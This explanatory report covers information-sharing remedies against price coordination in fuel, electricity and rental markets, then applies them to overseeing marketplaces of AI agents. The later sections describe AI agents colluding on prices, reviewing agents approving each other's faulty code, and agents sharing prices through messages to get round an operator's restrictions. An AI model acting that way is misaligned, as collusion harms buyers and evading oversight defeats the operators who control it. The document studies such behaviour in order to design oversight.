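In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Informed Sources and the five chains that shared petrol prices on its platform: BP, Caltex, Woolworths, Coles and 7-Eleven. The case concerned Melbourne, where the chains had learned to coordinate price increases. Under a December 2015 settlement, Informed Sources had to offer its data to app developers and researchers on reasonable commercial terms, and Coles left the platform when its contract ran out in April 2016. The ACCC expected both changes to increase competition.

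Neither worked as planned. Drivers gained almost nothing because no new price apps entered the market. Informed Sources began sending people once a day to read the price boards at about three-quarters of Coles's stations, then passed the figures to the other four chains. Those four still saw each other's prices every 15 or 30 minutes. Coles could send staff to look at nearby competitors or check consumer apps, but these gave it incomplete and often outdated information.

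Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, find that competition softened after Coles left. In their 2023 working paper of the same title, which used daily prices at 682 Melbourne stations from May 2015 to December 2017, margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, increases of roughly 50%. The published article reports the same pattern of higher margins and substantially higher profits.

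Byrne and colleagues explain why with a model in which two firms compete for drivers along a road. Both firms charge more when firm 1 must set its price first and firm 2 can respond, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a slow and a fast online shop. If each firm would earn a margin of 10 cents when they price at the same time, firm 1 chooses a margin of 15 cents when it goes first, and firm 2 responds with 12.5 cents.

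Both prices stay up because Firm 1 cannot see what its rival charges. If it could see its rival's 12.5 cents and respond, it would cut its own margin to 11.25. The rival would then go down to about 10.6, and the cuts would continue until both were back at 10. A firm that cannot see an undercut cannot respond to it, so its rival has less reason to price low. Losing the data made Coles less able to follow its rivals' price cuts, so it did not need to promise anything.

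| | Model: firm that moves first | Coles | Model: firm that responds | Coles's rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | +50% | +5.9 cents | +25% | +3.4 cents |
| Market share | −25% | −33% | +25% | +45% on average |
| Profit | +12.5% | +4% | +56% | +38 to 77% |

The pattern fits well for such a simple model. Coles earned much more per litre but lost a third of its market share, so its profit barely changed, while its rivals gained both margin and market share. After leaving the platform, Coles also began to change its prices less often than they did. The 45% rise in rivals' sales is presumably an average in which small chains count as much as large ones, because Coles ran only 22% of the stations and its lost customers could not have raised the combined sales of four large rivals by that much. The profit figures are less direct than the margins, because Byrne and colleagues calculated them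 from a model of where drivers buy fuel. They estimated the total gain at 33 million Australian dollars a year.

The evidence on margins compares them before and after Coles left. Coles lost its view of rivals in Sydney too, so Sydney can be used to check whether the same thing happened twice, but not to estimate what would have happened without the settlement. But the researchers had daily prices, so they could check whether margins changed when Coles left. They also found no mergers, tax changes or large oil shocks in the period that would explain an increase of this size, and the change lasted for years.

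The data do not show why margins rose. In the model, the firms compete, and neither punishes the other. But an appendix to the working paper shows that several models of collusion lead to the same predictions about prices, market shares and profits. The settlement may therefore have given Coles a commitment that softened competition, or it may have changed the terms of an existing tacit arrangement.

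The model may explain why no chain had left before, even if leaving was profitable. In it, the firm that stays informed gains 4.5 times as much as the one that becomes ignorant, so each would rather wait for another to leave. A regulator that removes one firm solves this problem for the sellers. The gain from leaving was probably also small, as Coles's 4% suggests.

### Why removing two might work

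Melbourne's petrol chains raise prices by about 15% over five to seven days at the end of each round of undercutting. One chain must be the first to raise prices across its whole network, which is expensive because a station whose price is 1% higher than its neighbours' can lose 10 to 30% of its sales.

*Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024) models price increases as a waiting game. Each chain decides when to raise its price. It loses sales until the others follow, but all the chains earn more once they have all raised their prices. When all five can see one another's prices, one increase triggers the others in quick succession. The first chain to move therefore loses little in sales, and some chain raises its price almost at once.

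After the settlement, the other four could no longer count on Coles to notice quickly if one of them raised prices first. But Coles could raise its prices first, because the others still saw them. The model therefore predicts that removing one chain doesn't stop rapid price increases, and the Melbourne prices support this prediction.

The result changes if two chains leave and neither can easily see the other's prices, because one may not notice when the other raises its price first. In a simplified version with only these two chains, suppose each gains G if both raise their prices, and a chain that raises alone loses L. Raising is worthwhile only if the chance that the other will also raise is at least L/(G + L). If L is half of G, that chance must be at least one in three. If L is three times G, it must be at least three in four, and a cautious chain will keep its price low. Byrne and colleagues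 use a more general version of this criterion, called risk dominance, and conclude that prices stay low only if raising prices first is costly enough.

Excluding two firms from price data and making price leadership expensive therefore work best together. Drivers who compare prices make leadership more expensive because they quickly leave the first chain to charge more. But the usual way to inform drivers is a public website, which the two excluded chains could also read. The remedy needs a way to inform drivers without letting those chains see prices again. No regulator has tried this remedy in this market, so the evidence for excluding two firms is theoretical, unlike the evidence about excluding one.

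### A rule that slows only price increases

A regulator can also limit how often sellers change their prices without changing what information is available. Byrne and colleagues warn that this may make coordination easier by giving sellers an obvious pattern to settle on. Germany later introduced such a limit. Since 1 April 2026, a law in the Bundestag's *Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpaket*, a package of fuel measures, has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. They can still cut prices at any time.

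The rule cut the average station's price changes from 20–22 a day to six or seven, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (Bundesregierung, 2026). In the first month, under 3% of changes broke the rule, and well over 90% of those violations came within half an hour of noon. Prices now peak once a day, compared with seven or eight times before April.

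This is a poor test of slower retaliation, because stations retaliate against a price cut by cutting their own prices, which they can still do as quickly as before. The public database shows a neighbour's new price within about a minute, so a station that loses customers at one o'clock can respond a few minutes later. But stations can no longer raise their prices again the same afternoon. Once two neighbours start undercutting each other, neither can end the price war until noon the next day, which makes starting one less attractive.

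The rule also makes it less risky to propose a higher price. A station that charges too much at noon can see that its neighbours have not followed and lower its price within minutes. One that charges too little must wait 24 hours to raise it. Every station therefore has a reason to start high, and knows when the others will do the same. In Melbourne, one seller had to raise its price first while the others waited, whereas German stations can now all raise theirs at noon.

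### How much did German margins rise?

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) is the first evaluation of the rule. It uses prices from about 15,000 stations for the two weeks before and after 1 April, and measures the retail margin as the price minus taxes and the three-day average wholesale price at the ports of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp.

The rule applied to every German station at once, so the researchers had no untreated German stations for comparison and used an interrupted time series instead. They estimated the level and trend of margins before the rule, assumed both would have continued without it, and attributed any break on 1 April to the rule. They controlled for permanent differences between stations, for the day of the week, and for holidays.

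Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on the controls. Diesel margins rose by 2.3 to 3.1 cents, which is not statistically significant, but the rule may still have affected them. With the full set of controls, the 95% confidence interval for diesel runs from about −2.6 to +7.3 cents, which includes an effect as large as the one on petrol. In the fortnight before the rule, diesel margins had swung by as much as 20 cents, while petrol margins had stayed within about two cents of their starting level.

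The main reason for caution about attributing the wider margins to the rule is the Iran war, which began on 28 February and sharply raised fuel prices. Pump prices tend to fall more slowly than wholesale prices when an oil shock eases, so margins could have widened in April without any new rule. The sample has more than 400,000 observations for each fuel, but all stations experienced the same war and the same rule, so for separating their effects it is closer to a sample of four weeks, which also included Easter. The timing is evidence for the rule as the cause, because petrol margins jumped as soon as it took effect. They reached about 8 cents above their earlier level within a week, then settled at just under 6 cents above it.

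The federal government describes the same weeks differently in its answer to parliament. It reports that the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April and peaked again on 8 April, then fell back to roughly its late-March level. The two accounts may differ because they use different wholesale prices. The government also reports that the gap between the price of crude oil and the wholesale price of petrol rose in early April and stayed at the higher level. If the government used German wholesale prices, and these rose relative to prices at the North Sea ports, Jung and colleagues would count refiners' or wholesalers' earnings as retail margin. This is only a guess, but the distinction matters because a rule about pump prices should mainly affect the stations.

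A second evaluation, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, used a different statistical model and found much the same result, with petrol prices rising by nearly 5 cents and diesel prices not noticeably changing. This agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but it does little to rule out the war as an explanation. A temporary fuel tax cut began only four weeks after the rule did, so any evaluation has to rely heavily on data from April.

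Neither estimate measures exactly what drivers paid. Compared with midnight, margins after the reform became about 5 cents lower at seven in the morning and 4 cents higher at noon. Drivers who learned to fill up before work may have avoided much of the increase, which an average of posted prices does not capture. Those who had to buy in the early afternoon, for instance on a long journey, fared worse.

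The increase was also 0.8 cents larger at small and independent stations than at those of the big brands. Jung and colleagues suggest that large brands held back because regulators watch them closely. The rule may also have discouraged undercutting, which small stations may rely on more to win customers. The price data alone cannot separate the two explanations.

### Can caution about future demand explain the rise?

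Even a station without rivals might raise its prices under such a rule. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) models a single station that sets a price at noon and can only keep or cut it later in the day. Demand may be high or low in each period. If demand is low at noon, the station still hesitates to charge a low price, because it could not raise the price later if demand picked up.

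Suppose a station has no costs, and its best price is 5 when demand is low and 10 when demand is high. Demand starts low and is equally likely to be low or high later in the day. Without the rule, the station charges 5 at first and then 7.5 on average. Under the rule, it starts at 6.67, then stays there if demand rises and drops to 5 if it doesn't, so its later price averages 5.83. The average over both periods is 6.25 either way, but buyers are better off under the rule because the price is lower when they want the most fuel.

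In Denter's model, the average price rises only if high demand is both likely enough and far stronger than low demand. The station then charges the high-demand price from the start. Under these conditions, that price is more than any low-demand customer would pay, so the station sells nothing while demand is low. Petrol stations do not normally stop selling whenever demand is low. The model explains why a one-sided rule raises the noon price, but its more realistic case does not produce the 5 to 6 cent rise in the average price that the evaluations found. Competition between stations would have to explain that rise, and Denter leaves the effect of competition as an open question.

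### Fifteen years of the Austrian rule

Austria introduced the same kind of limit in 2011, so there is much more evidence on its effects, but the findings are mixed. Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, describe some studies that found benefits for drivers, others that found higher profit margins, and a recent one that found no significant effect on prices. They also note that Andreas Mundt, the president of Germany's cartel office, had publicly expressed reservations about copying the Austrian model.

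Among the work that Denter reviews, Becker and colleagues compared Austria with a weighted combination of other countries and found that prices fell, especially for petrol. A theoretical model by Obradovits, in which two stations compete for drivers who search for low prices, showed how the rule could harm those drivers. Haucap and Müller tested it in the laboratory in 2012, and prices and profits tended to be higher than without regulation. (Haucap is also one of the researchers behind the first German evaluation.)

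*New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) used data from 2005 to 2018 and found that the Austrian rule at first lowered the price of standard petrol. Further transparency measures then counteracted this, and prices ended up higher. This helps to explain why earlier results differ, because a study that ends before the later measures will find a more favourable effect than one that includes them.

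Austria's system also differs from Germany's in what it publishes. As Jung and colleagues point out, Austria lists only the cheaper half of stations, so a station that charges more than its neighbours at noon risks disappearing from the list. Germany publishes every price, so drivers and rivals can see a station's price however high it is. Even a clear Austrian result would therefore be an uncertain guide to the effects of the German rule.

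### The noon rule in December 2026

The rule was apparently still in force in early December 2026, but it had lost much of its support. In July the cartel office confirmed that prices fluctuated far less, according to *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026). ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the lower prices supporters had hoped for had not arrived by September, when the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, took up the question of abolishing the rule. The motoring club ADAC called for abolition in *Maßnahmen zur Entlastung weiterentwickeln*. Most participants at an economics ministry roundtable agreed, according to the Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026), published on 4 December.

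The law requires an evaluation after one year, but few months in that year will be undisturbed. The first tax cut covered May and June. A second, lasting three months, was due to start around the beginning of October, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Weg für neuen Tankrabatt frei* (2026). On 2 December the cabinet adopted a draft law and an ordinance on a fuel price cap, as Rundschau Online's *Bundesregierung verschärft Regeln für Spritpreisdeckel* (2026) reported. July to September is therefore the longest stretch without a tax cut, and it should at least show whether petrol margins stayed high after the first weeks of the war.

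### Fixing prices for a whole day

Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme slows both price increases and price cuts. Since 2001, petrol stations have had to tell the state government each afternoon what they will charge the next day. The price takes effect at six in the morning and stays fixed for 24 hours. The government publishes all the prices in advance, so drivers can see where fuel will be cheapest. Each station chooses its price without knowing what the others are choosing for the same day.

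A one-day delay in punishment hardly matters to long-lived firms under the perfect-monitoring threshold. If FuelWatch lowers prices, it probably does so by keeping drivers better informed and by making the first station to raise its price keep that price for a full day. In Germany, a station that raises its price first can lower it again within minutes.

Economists have disputed the scheme's effect for years. In 2007 the ACCC estimated that it had lowered petrol prices in Perth, the state capital, by just under two cents a litre. Critics replied that other changes in Perth's petrol market could account for the difference, and a plan to extend the scheme nationwide failed in the Senate in 2008. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, two of the economists who studied the Coles settlement, later used FuelWatch's records to show how Perth's retailers learned to coordinate. BP led the others to a weekly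 price increase on Thursdays, followed by small daily cuts, and margins rose. The sellers took years to adapt, so the early estimates may predate the change in their behaviour. The regular daily timetable may have helped them coordinate by making each proposed price change easy to recognise.

### Delaying information about rivals' offers

The change in Alberta's wholesale electricity market came closer than any of the petrol cases to simply delaying what every seller sees. Generators there offer power at prices they choose, and the market operator used to publish all the offers shortly after each hour. The reports left out the companies' names, but some companies' offers followed such distinctive patterns that rivals could recognise them. The province's market monitor argued that this helped generators coordinate on higher prices, and in 2017 the utilities regulator ordered an end to the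 reports in that form. The operator still published complete offers, but only after about two months.

This lengthened the observation lag for all generators without changing how often they could revise their offers. It is therefore closer to the theory of delayed reports than anything in the petrol markets. However, the generators could still see the market price, from which a large producer can infer something about its rivals' offers. In the theory, batching helps patient partners only if nobody can work out the results early.

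Comparing electricity prices before and after 2017 would not isolate the effect, because control of several large coal plants changed hands and carbon costs rose in the same period, and both affect what generators charge. Examining the generators' offers would be a better test. If generators used the hourly reports to coordinate, they should have stopped adjusting their offers an hour or two after a particular rival changed its own, and the distinctive patterns in the offers should have disappeared once nobody could read them in time.

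## Delaying or blurring what agents see of one another as a tool of oversight

The operator of a marketplace for AI agents has more control over what the agents see than a petrol regulator has over what filling stations see. The operator can decide what each seller's agent learns about the others, when it learns it, and how often it can change its price. To compare these options, suppose ten agents sell similar products at 100 each, and at 10:20 one of them cuts its price to 90.

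| Tool | What happens to the other nine |
|---|---|
| Delay of one day | They see the cut at 10:20 the next day |
| Averaging over time | At 11:00 they see that this seller's price averaged 93.33 over the past hour |
| Pooling across agents | At 10:20 they see the average of all ten prices fall from 100 to 99 |
| Rounding to the nearest 25 | They see no change, because 90 rounds to 100 |
| Random noise | They see a price at 10:20, but its error may be larger than the cut |
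| Limit on frequency, with one change a day at midnight | The cut has to wait until midnight. They then see it at once but can't respond until the following midnight |
| Random timing | They see the cut at once, but each can respond only at its own next randomly timed update |

Random timing and limits on frequency leave the information intact but change when agents can act on it. Operators can also combine tools, such as averaging and rounding. Rounding each price to the nearest 25 makes the figures almost useless, but if agents see only the ten-seller average, rounding that average to the nearest 5 is enough to hide the price cut.

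### Keeping the overseer's own view complete

With any of these tools, the overseer can still record every price, message and sale as it happens, while showing the agents a delayed or less detailed version. In Alberta's electricity market after 2017, for example, the market operator still received every offer on time, while rival generators waited about two months to see them.

The danger is that information from the complete record reaches the agents as advice. An operator that uses live data on all sellers to recommend a price to each one acts like the mediator in Sugaya and Wolitzky's blind game, so it can support collusion even if no seller sees a rival's figures.

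The US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of using confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy (*Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). Hiding these data from the landlords would have changed little, since the software used them on every landlord's behalf. The settlement the two sides filed in November 2025 therefore restricts the software.

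### What the RealPage settlement hides

The settlement sets separate rules for using the software and for training its models. When the software calculates a rent, which the settlement calls runtime operation, it may use only the owner's own data and public information, with two exceptions. For a building with less than two years of history, it may use data from another owner's building if the building's owner has nothing comparable, but only from a different metropolitan area. It may also make limited use of surveys of competitors from before 30 September 2024.

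Under the settlement, RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data once the data is at least 12 months old and no longer concerns an active lease. Only about 7% of US leases run for more than a year, so the settlement treats any lease data older than 16 months as inactive. RealPage may train only one model on rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Its three existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models that use confidential data may not distinguish areas smaller than the country.

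Some terms regulate the recommended rents rather than information. The government alleged that the software never recommended a rent below a floor based on competitors' data but did let recommendations rise above the corresponding ceiling. RealPage must now let recommendations go below the floor by the same percentage as they can go above the ceiling, and each landlord must choose that percentage. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The government can also inspect the software's code, so it can examine how the software recommends rents for every landlord, while the landlords' view is restricted.

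A North Carolina federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina's own case against the company was still ongoing then, according to WSOC-TV.

Advertised rents remain visible, so landlords and their software can still respond to them immediately. The settlement mainly hides the means of undercutting quietly, such as a discount agreed with one tenant, and the occupancy figures that would show it had worked. This is a sensible target, because a price cut that rivals can't see is the hardest for a cartel to punish. But if most landlords charge what they advertise, the settlement does little to stop them from watching one another.

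Later settlements with landlords in the same case go further in some respects. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a property manager, counts past data as sensitive, along with data that become revealing only when combined with figures from other buildings. Willow Bridge may not pool rents or occupancy across buildings with different owners, even to train its own software. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, another manager, describes a similar ban for any outside software that Pinnacle uses. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026) lists Seattle, Hoboken and Spokane among several cities that have gone further and banned such software when it coordinates rents.

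Nobody appears to have published a study of how rents have changed since the settlement. The best evidence on what is at stake comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), which used rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 to test whether landlords priced as if each maximised its own profit or as if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Joint profit maximisation fitted the data better for users of the same software, but not for users of different software. The difference in rent was about $25 a month per apartment. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms, so they can't say how the coordination came about or whether old training data would be enough to preserve it. A future study will also have to separate the effects of the settlement from those of the city bans, some of which took effect only months earlier.

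### What antitrust enforcers say about old and pooled data

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) in the Agri Stats case sets out the US government's general view of such data. Agri Stats collected prices, costs and output from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sent them detailed comparisons. The Department considers shared information more dangerous the more closely it reflects prices, output or costs, the more detailed and recent it is, and the more competitors can trust it. It sets no safe age or level of detail, and notes that information several months old may still be current if contracts are renewed only once or twice a year. By that reasoning, RealPage's 12-month limit covers about one round of leases, but the same limit would cover thousands of price changes at an online shop.

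The proposed settlement requires the data in Agri Stats reports to be 45 days old on average or, for data that reflect production decisions, 90 days from the decision. The 45-day rule removes the weekly reports, whose data were 6 to 13 days old, but hardly affects the monthly ones, whose data were already 30 to 60 days old. Most of the change comes from other terms, under which Agri Stats must stop its sales reports, replace most figures for individual plants and companies with averages, and sell the remaining reports to meat buyers as well as processors.

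Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports because of private lawsuits. The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, estimated that when processors stopped taking part, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. These are one side's estimates in a lawsuit, and "up to" presumably means the largest of several. They measure the effect of removing the reports altogether, so they don't show what delaying the reports or making them less detailed would achieve.

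Pooling rules need care because each contributor knows its own figure and can subtract it. Statistics in the larger categories of Agri Stats reports must combine data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70%. If three processors supply 60%, 39% and 1%, the second can remove its own data, and about 98% of what remains belongs to the largest. Agri Stats is no longer allowed to reveal who took part in a report, which makes the subtraction harder, but processors in a small industry can often guess. A stricter rule would cap the largest contributor's share of the data that remains after the second largest removes its own.

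### How long a delay would have to be

With perfect monitoring and n equal sellers of the same product, collusion survives a total reaction time t as long as

rt ≤ ln(n/(n − 1)).

At a discount rate of 10% a year, two sellers can collude even if each price cut goes unpunished for up to 6.9 years. The limit is 4.1 years for three sellers and just over one year for ten. The table applies the formula to delays that regulators have imposed. Real markets differ from this simple model, so the figures indicate only the scale.

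| Delay | Where it comes from | Number of sellers from which it defeats collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Agri Stats, most data | 82 |
| 2 months | Alberta electricity offers | 61 |
| 90 days | Agri Stats, production decisions | 42 |
| 12 months | RealPage, minimum age of training data | 11 |
| 16 months | RealPage, leases that count as inactive | 9 |

Most markets where people worry about collusion have far fewer sellers than these, and few operators could withhold information for seven years, so delay alone rarely stops patient agents from colluding.

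A shorter delay is enough to prevent collusion when relationships are short. If interest is negligible and a relationship lasts L on average, the discount rate is 1/L, so the delay has to be longer than L × ln(n/(n − 1)). For two agents, that is 69% of the relationship's expected length. A delay of 21 days would therefore prevent collusion between two agents that expect to trade with each other for a month, and just over three days would be enough for ten such agents.

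An operator can shorten relationships by changing which agents meet. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, changing partners every round cut the gains from cooperation by about half or more. But replacing an agent doesn't end the relationship if its successor inherits its notes or the firm behind it keeps giving the same instructions. In that case L is how long the firms expect to compete, which may be decades.

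### What agents can work out for themselves

The calculation also assumes that agents learn of a rival's price cut only through the channel that the overseer delays, but they can often detect one from their own sales. Suppose a seller's sales arrive independently at a steady rate until a rival's secret discount takes a fifth of its customers. The shortfall reaches two standard deviations by the time the seller would normally have made about 100 sales. That takes a day for an online shop that normally sells 100 items a day, but almost two years for a landlord who normally signs one lease a week. Delaying data on rivals is therefore much more promising for rents than for fast-selling goods.

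Posted prices are harder still to hide, because customers have to see them and an agent can visit a rival's page as a customer would. An operator could block such visits, but the agent's owner could buy the same data from a company that collects it. Blurring works best where prices aren't public, as in sealed bids, prices that agents negotiate privately with each buyer, or a company's internal market for computing time. Even there, agents can reveal their identities through their style of bidding or pricing, as some of Alberta's generators did.

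Agents can also deliberately disclose information that an operator hides. The advocacy group Economic Liberties objects that the Agri Stats settlement could be evaded by posting sensitive information on a public website. Language-model agents could tell each other their prices in ordinary messages, or in any free text that other agents read, such as a product description. Free chat greatly increased collusion among students, so an operator that hides prices but leaves such channels open may achieve very little. Closing the channels would not always prevent collusion either, since Melbourne's petrol chains negotiated price increases through prices alone.

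### Losing track of the culprit

Showing agents only pooled data weakens their evidence much more than delaying the data does, provided they can't get around the pooling. Suppose each seller's price varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 5. If one seller cuts its price by 10, its own price moves by two standard deviations. The average price of 100 sellers moves by only 0.1, which is 0.2 of that average's standard deviation of 0.5. An agent that did detect the cut could punish it only with a price cut that affects everyone, including the 98 other sellers that had kept to the arrangement.

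Agents that keep long records can recover some of the evidence that pooling removes. If the seller keeps its price low for 100 days, the cut again shows up at two standard deviations in the 100-day average of the pooled price. But over that time, costs and demand usually drift, sellers enter and leave, and firms replace their software, so a small fall in the average has many possible explanations. A delay gives these changes time to accumulate before anyone can respond, though it does not add ambiguity by itself.

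Real agents may also be less capable than the theory assumes. An agent that no longer remembers what it did at the time can't easily interpret delayed information about a rival, which may have happened at the longest delay in Nishimoto and colleagues' game. Operators who control their agents' memory could use this limitation. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, replacing full histories with summaries lowered prices about as much as hiding rivals' prices did. Delays may therefore affect language-model agents more than the formula predicts, at least until the agents get better at keeping records.

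### Limits on how often and when agents act

Much of the harm from fast pricing can occur without collusion, and so without firms watching one another for defections. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein build on Brown and MacKay's finding that a single firm with faster software can raise every firm's prices. They argue that antitrust law can't address this because each firm is pursuing its own interest and there is no agreement to prosecute. They propose regulating when and how firms set prices, and consider limiting how often firms can change prices and banning algorithms that rely on rivals' prices.

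To work, a limit on how often firms can change prices has to slow the fast firm to the speed of the slow one. In Brown and MacKay's data, retailer A could reprice at any hour and retailers D and E only once a week. If the law allowed one change a day, A could still answer a weekly rival's new price the next morning and keep its response in place for six days out of seven. In practice the fast retailers often take two or three days to respond, so a daily limit would probably change nothing in this market. Requiring all retailers to reprice once a week on the same day would remove the difference in speed, but their prices would then be up to a week behind their costs. This would be expensive for AI agents that sell electricity or computing time, where costs can change by the hour.

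A common day also synchronizes price changes, which helped learning algorithms reach high prices in simulations. Based on their results, Conjeaud and colleagues warn against schemes such as FuelWatch that combine simultaneous price changes with full publicity. They suggest that randomly varying when algorithms update could reduce collusion. Random timing would also make it harder to find the hours when competitors are inactive, which is when one vendor of pricing software advises its customers to schedule their most aggressive price changes.

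Simultaneous repricing stops a fast firm from following a slow one but helps algorithms coordinate. Random timing breaks up that coordination but lets each seller see its rival's price before its own next update. It therefore needs to be combined with some restriction on seeing current prices, such as publishing only time averages, although in the simulations these averages ended the coordination without making prices competitive.

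### When hiding information backfires

The theory of batched reports suggests that an overseer could accidentally make collusion easier. In the partnership described earlier, a round fails with probability 0.2 if both partners cooperate and 0.6 if one defects, so false alarms destroy half the value of cooperating. If an overseer adds noise by reversing one result in five at random, these probabilities become 0.32 and 0.56, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.75, and the loss from false alarms exceeds the value of cooperating. But if the overseer also releases the noisy results in batches of four, the loss falls to a third of that value, which leaves the partners better off than they were before the overseer intervened.

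Sellers could use the batches only if they expected roughly 200 more rounds together and learned nothing before each batch arrived. Most sellers don't meet the second condition because they see their own sales immediately. The risk is greater for agents that get all their feedback from the overseer, such as a team that learns only its joint score. For these agents, the overseer can release each result after its own irregular lag instead of in regular batches, which in theory removes the advantage. It can also withhold the results permanently. The students' failure to benefit from delayed information is little reassurance here, because copies of one model may coordinate better than strangers.

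Uneven restrictions have backfired in petrol markets. Margins rose after one Australian chain lost fast access to four rivals' prices, and again after Germany limited price increases but not price cuts. An operator can avoid this unevenness by applying the same limit to every seller, and to price cuts as well as increases.

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, raise a different objection, which is that sharing detailed data can lower prices. A landlord who knew that a rival had empty apartments would cut its rent to compete for tenants, and would charge more when the rival was full. In their model, this rivalry over each situation brings rents down on average. They argue that the RealPage settlement removes exactly the recent local data that such competition needs. They also doubt that there was much harm to prevent. US apartments were 94.3% occupied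 in February 2026, so a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to rivals that are nearly full anyway, and coordinating with those rivals adds little. (Two of the four have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.)

Their argument assumes that landlords who see the data will use them to compete. Calder-Wang and Kim's test suggests that landlords using the same software did not compete, in which case better data on empty apartments would only have improved their joint price. But the two also found that landlords who used the software lowered rents more than others in the 2008–2010 recession and filled more apartments. Part of this responsiveness presumably came from the landlord's own data, which the settlement still allows the software to use, but nobody has measured how much.

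### Protecting cooperation that people want

Delay weakens the delivery robots' cooperation as much as the bidders' collusion, so an operator has to decide which agents compete with each other and restrict only what those agents see.

Agents also catch each other's mistakes, and delaying what they see slows this down. Suppose a faulty agent sends a wrong payment every minute, and another agent would stop it within a minute of noticing. If the second agent sees the payments an hour late, about sixty go out instead of one or two. The overseer still sees the fault at once and could step in itself, but only if it can keep up with everything the agents do. If it can't, it should pass on reports of faults immediately and delay only the commercial details.

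Agents that check each other can also collude, as in Cahyono's experiment, where pairs approved each other's code without seeing the evidence. Delaying the code would make the checks worse. Showing the reviewer the complete code at once and hiding who wrote it would work better. The reviewer could then find errors but couldn't return a favour or punish a strict colleague. Two copies of the same model might still recognise each other's style, so the operator should also vary which models review which.

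### What to measure in a trial

An operator that wants to test one of these tools should randomly assign whole markets rather than individual sellers, because sellers in the same market respond to each other. It should record results for several weeks before and after the change. Suppose average margins vary between markets with a standard deviation of 10%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3% difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 174 markets with the new rule and 174 without. If markets' earlier and later margins have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier margins reduces the number to about 63 in each group.

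The main outcome to measure should be what buyers pay relative to sellers' costs. Posted prices can be a misleading guide to what buyers pay. German drivers, for example, avoided part of the noon price increase by learning to fill up in the morning. For agents that don't sell anything, the equivalent outcome is harm to those outside the arrangement, measured, for example, by the number of faulty code changes that reviewers approve.

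The operator also has to check that the delay or blurring hides what it is meant to hide. The operator can train a simple model to guess each rival's current price from everything one agent can see, including its own sales. If the guesses are almost as good after the change as before, the agents can probably guess too. The operator can also read the agents' messages and notes for discussion of rivals, although agents may not write down everything that affects their choices.

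The operator can test whether the agents still punish each other by adding a seller that sometimes cuts its price and sometimes raises it. If the agents are punishing undercutting, they should retaliate only after the cuts. If they react the same way to both, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's algorithms did, something else may be keeping prices high, and hiding more information from the agents may not lower them.

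The operator should track the harms just as closely. Before the trial, it should record how long agents take to catch one another's errors, how often joint tasks succeed and how quickly prices follow changes in cost, and decide how much worse each measure can get before the experiment is stopped.

Finally, a few weeks are too short to test the tool. Margins in German two-station markets took about a year to rise after both stations adopted pricing software, and Perth's petrol retailers took several years to learn to coordinate under FuelWatch. The operator should keep some markets under the old rules for at least a year and later restore full visibility in some of the others. If prices fell when the operator hid the information and rise again once it is visible, the tool is the likely cause.
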